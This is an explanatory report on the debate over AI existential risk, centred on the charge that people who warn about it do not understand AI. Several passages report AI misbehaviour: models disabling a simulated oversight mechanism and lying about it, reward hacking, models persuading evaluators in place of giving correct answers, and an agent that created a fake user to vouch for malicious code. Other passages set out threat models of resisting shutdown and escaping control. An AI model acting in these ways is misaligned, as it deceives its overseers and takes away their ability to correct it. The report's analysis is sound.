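# Are people who warn about AI risk uninformed about AI? The charge, the dispute and the evidence

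## The warnings, the people who give them and the people who dismiss them

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether machines more capable than people could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing, raised this worry in the last century, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Few people took an interest in it until 2023, when the heads of several AI companies and many prominent scientists publicly endorsed it. By the autumn of 2026, cable news was covering it. Throughout the debate, people on each side have accused the other of not understanding AI.

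Journalists often call one side or the other "critics", which is ambiguous. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) uses "AI critics" for the people who have long warned about extinction. But Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, is also an AI critic, and she objects to putting extinction first. People who attack the extinction warnings can be called critics too. This report uses *warner* for someone who argues in public that AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and *risk sceptic* for someone who argues that such warnings are mistaken or exaggerated. "Doomer" is a usually derogatory label for warners.

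### The vocabulary

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A permanent loss of human power to machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be one, because the survivors could rebuild.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. In a post that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone else's figure may cover all of future time, or include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so two P(doom) figures often refer to different outcomes or periods. People who warn about AI don't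 necessarily think disaster is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 15% expects humanity to avoid it, but may still think that 15% is a reason to stop.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but is far from being one now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as a machine that far outdoes people at mental work "in virtually all domains of interest", according to *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings. No existing model meets that definition. A system that outdid the best people at physics, law, business strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else.

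*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is harder than it sounds. Developers once trained an agent on a racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming this would lead it to win. The agent instead learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. An agent that has to cure malaria and one that has to make paper clips would both do better with more money and more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the paper clip thought experiment famous. In it, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips takes resources from every other human activity, then fights the people who try to stop it, because stopping it would mean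 fewer paper clips.

### The core warning

Warners differ over details and dates, but most of their arguments pass through these steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals that the developers intended.
3. The systems act on the goals they do have, gathering resources and resisting interference on the way.
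4. People find that they can no longer correct the systems or switch them off.
5. Humanity loses control of its future for good, and may die out.

The claim about unreliable goals concerns present systems, and small-scale evidence supports it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that place rather than to get the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its behaviour in training. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but did not make the answers right more often. That faults of this kind would persist in a system far more capable than its makers is a prediction nobody can yet test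 directly.

The risk of AI acting on the wrong goals is partly a current one and partly a future one. In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. Because the instruction was extreme and the oversight was simulated, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do.

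The other steps, in which machines surpass people, escape correction and end human control, all concern future systems. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. AI agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. The length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest systems, though still not superintelligent, can often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

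Short versions of the argument tend to leave out that a system able and inclined to escape control also needs an opportunity, which people provide. Bengio and colleagues divide this opportunity into how critical the processes are that the system touches, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that can rent computers over the internet could in principle copy itself to new machines, while the same model answering questions for a shop's customers has far less scope. Commercial pressure pushes companies to grant more access, and on this point the warning depends on claims about business and politics as much as on claims about software.

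### The people who warn

The best-known people warning about AI risk are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries most about AI systems adopting survival as a subgoal, because a system that has to stay on to do its job has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Eminence in the field does not settle the matter, since Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the extinction warnings are nonsense.

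An older group of theorists, including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the warning before modern systems existed, so they reasoned from general ideas about goals and agents. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about the danger since the early 2000s. Good had reasoned the same way in 1965 when he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The charge that warners do not know current AI systems fits this group most easily.

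The charge of being uninformed fits the safety staff of AI companies least. Hubinger is one of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked on safety before leading a company. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper about AI safety with Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These people work or have worked with frontier models. Their careers, and sometimes their fortunes, are also tied to those models, which some risk sceptics hold against their testimony.

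### Public warnings from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a warning about superintelligent machines. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term effect "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The warning was entirely about the future, and no AI system at the time could write a passable school essay.

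The next two came within ten weeks of each other in 2023, and people often confuse them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The letter asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and also whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Its notes cite Bostrom alongside a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who belong to a different camp. A signature on the letter, such as Marcus's, is therefore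 weak evidence that the signer expects extinction.

The second document, the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May, is a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and naming pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it came out. This time the signatories included company heads. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, together with Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had not signed. The Statement was easy to sign because it gives no probability, date or mechanism and calls for no particular policy. The signatures are good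 evidence that many people who know the technology take extinction seriously as a possibility, but they provide little evidence of how likely any of them thought it was.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed less doubt in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" refers to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods.

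In September 2026, warnings came from inside the AI companies after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several executives endorsed slowing the technology down, and the argument over whether such scenarios are plausible intensified, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

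### The people who dismiss the warnings

LeCun is the most eminent risk sceptic and among the least worried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also calls Amodei "deluded". LeCun gave his reasons at a press event in Seoul that October, which 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Outside mathematics and software, he said, current AI repeats knowledge that people have already accumulated, and it understands too little of the physical world to control anybody. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also argued that because AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take over. Many warners could accept his remark about current AI, because their argument is about later systems. His claim about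 gradual progress is the one that conflicts with their warning, and it is a forecast, as the warning is.

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist and public intellectual, not an AI researcher. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and repeated that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the paper clips. The letter's subtitle nonetheless describes the dangers of AI as real, and a later essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Bostrom meant the paper-clip story as an illustration, so an objection counts against the core warning only if it addresses his general thesis about goals and means.

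"Optimist" describes LeCun well enough, but not Marcus, who writes that AI is already doing harm, that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are dangerous concentrations of power. Marcus disputes the last step in the argument for extinction. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, it would still have to kill every human being, and Marcus has never seen a warner explain with any sophistication how that would happen. This objection barely affects the case for a lesser catastrophe, a permanent loss of control.

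The word doesn't suit the science writer Philip Ball either. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Bostrom and Hawking gave their warnings in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which is evidence against Ball's claim if he means that the industry started the story. It is easier to believe that the companies have since spread it and may have profited from it, and Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has made them richer.

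Some risk sceptics accept most of the argument but reject its urgency. The July 2025 Brookings essay calls it extremely risky to develop superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, but gives the problem low priority because superintelligence seemed remote. It cites signs that progress had slowed and the lack of any evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research. That judgement looks weaker in hindsight.

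Finally, some critics of AI object to the attention that existential risk receives. Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones shifts money and lawmakers' time away from people AI is already hurting, for example through biased software. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar point a month later, though Meta's interests are rather different from hers. Neither argument is evidence that the risk is small. The US executive order on AI, issued five months after the Statement, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

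## The claim that those who warn do not understand AI, and how the argument works

The *charge of ignorance* is the claim that a person's view of AI risk deserves little weight because that person does not know current AI systems. People usually make it in one dismissive sentence, but it has the form of an argument:

1. This person does not know current AI systems.
2. Nobody can judge the risk from AI without that knowledge.
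3. So this person's warning deserves little weight.

The first premise is about an individual, so it can be true of one person who warns and false of another. Hawking was a physicist who never built AI systems, while Hinton helped develop the methods people use to train them. The second premise is about the subject, and without it the first would only describe someone's education. People who make the charge rarely argue for the second premise and seem to think it obvious.

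### Testimony and argument

Some warnings have to be taken on trust. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and a listener can't check that figure, so its value depends on what Hubinger knows. Other warnings come with reasons that a listener can examine, such as Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence. Whether that argument is good doesn't depend on Bostrom's experience with computers.

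The charge of ignorance affects only the part of a warning that rests on trust. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, then hears a warning from a researcher who would be three times as likely to give it if the danger were real as if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If the listener then learns that the researcher knows nothing about AI and would have given the same warning in either case, the probability should return to 10%. It should not fall below that, because an uninformed warning is not evidence of safety.

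In practice the two kinds of warning overlap, since most arguments contain facts that the audience takes on trust. Someone who says that AI models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism is relying on an experiment, and listeners who don't read about it themselves have to trust the speaker's description. An ignorant speaker may well misdescribe the experiment, but a risk sceptic can then point out the mistake. Doing so damages the warning more than any remark about the speaker's background, and it works against experts too.

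### The charge against outsiders

An early version of the claim came from a panel convened in 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI society, to consider fears of losing control of AI. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who shares the worry, reports in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to the warnings, that the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel also suggested telling outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It assumed that the alarm came from people outside the field.

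Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google, made the best-known comparison while he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from current software to software that would "turn evil". He said he did not work on preventing that for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on it productively now. By March 2016 he had shortened this to "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He added that he didn't object to other people forming committees to study the matter.

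In the 2015 article, the reporter, not Ng, called Musk and Hawking "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", though people often cite Ng's line as if it accused warners of ignorance. Ng said that translation systems had been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In a Quora answer, republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence*, he added that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. He said a shortage of labelled data therefore held deep learning back.

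Ng's evidence supports the claim that the AI of 2015 was not about to threaten humanity, which the leading people warning about AI did not deny. It doesn't support "hundreds of years", which required a forecast. In the same Quora answer, he wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". So Ng was assuming something like the second premise, that the risk should be judged by the limits of present systems.

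Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked a particular warner. In September 2016 Etzioni, in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, wrote that Bostrom was a philosopher, whereas assessing risks in numbers is a job for actuaries. He also complained that Bostrom's dates for human-level AI came from surveys of groups such as the participants in a conference in Thessaloniki. Etzioni then offered a survey of his own. At his request, AAAI had asked 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty replied:

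| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He made the most serious attempt of all the sceptics here to back the charge with data. If the people who know AI best disagree with Bostrom, that is some reason to think he has missed something.

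The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the fellows had answered a question about dates, while Etzioni's headline was about danger. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom had written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near. He had also asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic.

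Warners were already saying before Etzioni's survey that distant dates were compatible with their view. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two warners explained that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin early because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades. Etzioni's survey therefore counted against a claim these warners had not made. In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni stood by the data but apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

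### Musk, Zuckerberg and Brooks in 2017

In the most famous exchange of that period, the warner accused his critic of not understanding AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live video in July 2017 that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that in some ways they were being "pretty irresponsible". He was complaining about the effects of such warnings, which doesn't imply that the people giving them were uninformed. Musk answered on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, describes what came next. Zuckerberg wrote a post that mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper on AI, as if to show that he understood the subject. Meanwhile Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning, made the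 same charge against Musk: "Many of us have tried to educate him".

As part of those attempts, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his house in November 2014 with LeCun and another Facebook AI researcher, but they failed to change his mind, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). So Musk had heard the case from people who built the systems, and still disagreed. In the public exchange, none of Musk, Zuckerberg and Domingos named a fact about AI that an opponent had got wrong. Musk's evidence was a private conversation, and a paper by Facebook's researchers doesn't show what their employer knows.

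Understanding AI was also a high standard for anyone to meet. In April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many of his company's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand".

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated the first premise most plainly. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that, at an MIT event in July 2017, he said people such as Musk "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. In a fuller interview from the same period, excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as examples. Neither worked in AI, but Brooks did not mention Russell,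 a counterexample who had worked in the field for decades.

In October 2017 Brooks explained why outsiders would overrate AI, which others who made the charge had not done. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review, he argued that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it has the competence of a person who could do the same. A program of that time could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can do that can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play, but the program could not. Readers of a news story about the program would therefore overrate it, while its makers would not.

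This supports the second premise, at least for claims about how close dangerous AI is. But the argument depends on when it is made. Present-day chatbots answer Brooks's Frisbee questions easily, so someone whose picture of AI dates from 2017 would now underrate the technology. Ignorance of current systems can make people too worried or not worried enough.

Brooks also made an argument that doesn't depend on how much he or his opponents know about AI. He wrote that superintelligent machines won't take us by surprise, because less intelligent and less belligerent ones will come first and people will have time to adapt. He directed this argument at AI researchers as well as pundits.

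### The charge after insiders joined the warners

By 2018 the accusation had come to divide the debate into two camps. Metz reported that, at a conference in Palm Springs that March, Etzioni said Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers rather than people working on AI. Etzioni called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. That became much harder to say in the spring of 2023, when Hinton left Google and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk. Sceptics kept objecting, but most of the prominent ones now did so on other grounds.

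LeCun's dispute with Hinton and Bengio, who plainly knew how neural networks work, was about how capable present systems are. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that language models "just do not understand how the world works" and could not plan or really reason. In the same interview, which Business Insider summarised, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. This is a strong form of the second premise, because it makes current capabilities the test of whether the question is worth discussing at all. His evidence was his own assessment of the models, and Hinton and Bengio drew a different conclusion from their knowledge of the same technology.

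LeCun makes a better argument on Facebook, which Yampolskiy quotes. He argues that evolution gave people a desire to control resources and influence others, but engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. People who warn about AI imagine a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a cup of coffee. LeCun wrote that engineers would have to be brilliant to build a robot that effective and stupid to leave out any safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that such drives can appear without anyone building them in, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. This disagreement is about machines, so a reader can follow it without deciding which side is better informed.

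A week after the Statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

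If that were true, it would hold for every future system as well as the present ones, and nobody would need to know much about current AI to see it. But it is not very convincing, because the racing-game agent was not alive either and still pursued something its developers did not want. Andreessen also asked what observation would prove the warners wrong, which is a fair question no matter who asks it.

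He attributed the warnings to vanity, salaries and membership of what he called a cult. He did not rely on the charge of ignorance, and even conceded that some of the "true believers" were "actual innovators of the technology". Ng's letter responding to the Statement, "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!", also described the worried people as prominent computer scientists. Eight years earlier, the article about Ng's Mars comparison had contrasted him with people who did not know the technology.

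### Four accusations that people confuse with ignorance

Several of these statements accuse those who warn about AI of something other than ignorance. A reply to one accusation therefore often leaves another unanswered.

| Accusation | What the accuser claims | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The warner does not know current AI systems | Evidence that the warner does know them |
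| Bad motive | The warner gains by giving the warning | Evidence that the warner believes it, or has lost by it |
| Science fiction | The warning comes from stories, or from picturing machines as people | A case for the warning that needs neither |
| Distraction | The warning takes attention from harms that AI is already doing | Evidence that it does not |
| Wrong expertise | The warner is an expert in the wrong subject | An account of which subject is the right one |

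Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the social harms of AI, said of the Statement: "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes this along with Baker's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from exploited labour, stolen data and the energy that AI consumes. Baker alleges a bad motive and distraction, not ignorance, and people who disguise hype as alarm presumably know that it is hype.

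In May 2026 LeCun also questioned the motives of AI executives. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said in an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is reasonable to discount what chief executives say about their products for this reason. The objection applies less to Hinton, who had left Google before giving his warnings. Like the charge of ignorance, it affects only how far to trust someone's word, because an argument from somebody with shares in an AI company may still be sound.

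LeCun made the science fiction accusation in June 2023, when he told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends. The accusation applies to anyone who imagines a machine that resents its makers, but not to the example of the paper-clip machine, which causes trouble precisely because it has no human nature.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents a variant of the argument that contradicts the charge of ignorance. It attributes the warnings to "people who should know better", takes it as settled that they are wrong, and discusses only why they say such things.

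The accusation that someone has the wrong expertise is the hardest to separate from the accusation of ignorance, because people use a job title as a stand-in for knowledge. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, wrote that several prominent public figures had issued warnings, "none of whom are actual AI experts", and named Musk, Hawking and Henry Kissinger. That describes their professions rather than what they know about AI. A philosopher may follow current systems closely, and an engineer who has spent a career on one kind of image recognition may know little about the rest of the field, let alone about how companies and governments behave under pressure. If Etzioni's remark about actuaries means that only actuaries may put numbers on risk, it disqualifies both Bostrom and the 80 AAAI fellows whose answers Etzioni used against him.

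Some writers combine all of these criticisms. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt lists criteria for spotting a "doomer", which include inventing scenarios without evidence, having seen too much science fiction and wanting money from frightened people. Someone who warns about AI could meet all of her criteria and still know a great deal about it.

### The same charge against risk sceptics

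People who warn about AI risk make a similar charge against sceptics. Yampolskiy sorts sceptics into types according to why he thinks they are wrong, and three of the types concern knowledge. *Non-experts* comment on AI safety without any training in it. *Wrong experts* are AI researchers who know how to build systems but have not studied how those systems might become dangerous, much as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. The third type is people who are unaware of the main books and papers on AI risk. He also lists professional sceptics, people who have met only weak versions of the argument for AI risk, and people whose income depends on AI.

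The same argument can be made against someone who dismisses AI risk, which is that they do not know the literature on it, that nobody can judge the risk without that literature, and that their dismissal therefore deserves little weight. This version has the same weakness as the original. LeCun's argument about the coffee robot is no worse for coming from a "wrong expert", and anyone who thinks it fails has to say where it goes wrong.

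The first premise also needs evidence about individuals here, and a typology can't supply it. LeCun and Etzioni both attended a private meeting on AI risk with Bostrom at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Yampolskiy himself notes that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety. Their scepticism is therefore unlikely to come from not having heard about the problem.

Yampolskiy holds the two sides to different standards. He answers the objection that many AI safety researchers do not write code by saying that people can understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons without working in a laboratory. That is a good reply, but by the same reasoning a person can find a flaw in Bostrom's argument without publishing on AI safety. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that facts are not settled by voting. Yet he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that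 contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, by which he chiefly means the consensus of the AI safety community. People who join that community tend to be worried already, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Yampolskiy makes the claim most strongly when he writes that it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. That would make staying unconvinced a sign that someone has not studied properly or is not very sharp, so there could hardly be an informed sceptic. But most of the paper consists of replies to more than thirty objections, and readers can judge those replies without accepting anything he says about the people who raise them.

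The charge of ignorance is in one respect better founded when it is made against sceptics. Someone who sets out to refute an argument has to know what it is, but it is less obvious that someone who worries about future machines has to know the present ones in detail. Etzioni's survey did not address Bostrom's argument because it tested a claim about timing that Bostrom had not made. But Dafoe and Russell showed this by quoting Bostrom's book, so they did not need to speculate about how carefully Etzioni had read it.

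Brooks has both made and faced this accusation. In his October 2017 essay he complained about debates over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human abilities: "I am told that I do not understand how powerful AGI will be." He replied, correctly, that this is not an argument. But he had made a similar accusation in July, when he dismissed people who warn about AI because they did not work in the field. The understanding his opponents demanded was even harder to acquire, because no AGI existed and so nobody could know its properties from experience.

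Each side proposes education as the remedy. The AAAI panel wanted to inform people outside the field, Domingos tried to teach Musk, and Yampolskiy sees education as the only way to reduce what he calls denialism among AI researchers. All of them assume that their opponents would change their minds if they knew more. But Musk did not change his mind after his dinner with Facebook's researchers, and neither did Etzioni, despite his history in AI safety.

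## The warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026 and the response

In 2017 Brooks could dismiss people who feared AI by pointing out that they did not work on it. The warnings of September 2026 came from people who had trained models at the leading companies or studied how to control them. Risk sceptics could not sensibly say that these people did not know current AI systems, so they had to object in other ways.

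### The resignation and the statements that followed

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and said both were racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

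Coxon reported that AI developers sincerely think their work could "kill us all" before the decade ends, and that executives express a fear in private that they tone down for the press. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He thought many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped that companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

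His former colleagues confirmed the testimony. Within two hours Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He disagreed in part, because he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Both were mostly talking about systems that nobody has built yet. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. Coxon told CNN that he was scared of AI improving itself, not of what models can do now.

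Zeteo collected more replies from people in the industry. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such an outcome had been "literally my day job". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace. These replies show that the belief is sincere and not rare inside the companies, but they do not show how many employees hold it, because the people who replied chose to do so. Coxon's own remark about OpenAI suggests that the belief is far from universal there.

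Paul Christiano's statement came out the next day, and Chivers reported it as support for Coxon's warning. In fact Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, does not mention Coxon. He was explaining why he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and unlike Coxon he set out an argument:

1. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research.
2. Each improvement would then supply more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements.
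3. Within six months of full automation, this could produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade had.
4. Developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks.
5. A superintelligence that developers had trained without much better methods of alignment would escape human control for good.

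Christiano called his forecast of when AI could automate research "extremely uncertain". In a footnote he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the numbers were his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

By November he was more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He cited a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. In an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover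 risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

The figures that people quoted that autumn look alike, but they cover different outcomes and periods:

| Who | When (2026) | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 9 September | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | 9 September | Human extinction | Not stated | 10% is reasonable |
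| Christiano | 9 September | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 29 September | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Christiano | 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Nanda gave his figure in one of the video testimonials that Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected from current and former AI company staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

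Christiano's estimate for a single year rose from 4% to about 10% in ten weeks. One reason he gave was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Knowledge of current systems matters for a claim about the next twelve months, because someone who had missed those results would have lacked that reason to revise the estimate.

### The replies

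President Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the idea in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", an accusation of bad motive rather than ignorance.

Other critics attacked Coxon personally. Gary Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but he defended Coxon against several of these attacks. Marcus had seen lies about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, which may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Someone had called Coxon an entry-level employee, although he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Another thread called him a Democratic operative, without real evidence. The attacks on his seniority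 were an attempt to revive the charge of ignorance, but they were factually wrong. Even if the claim about his politics had been true, it would not have shown how much he knew about AI.

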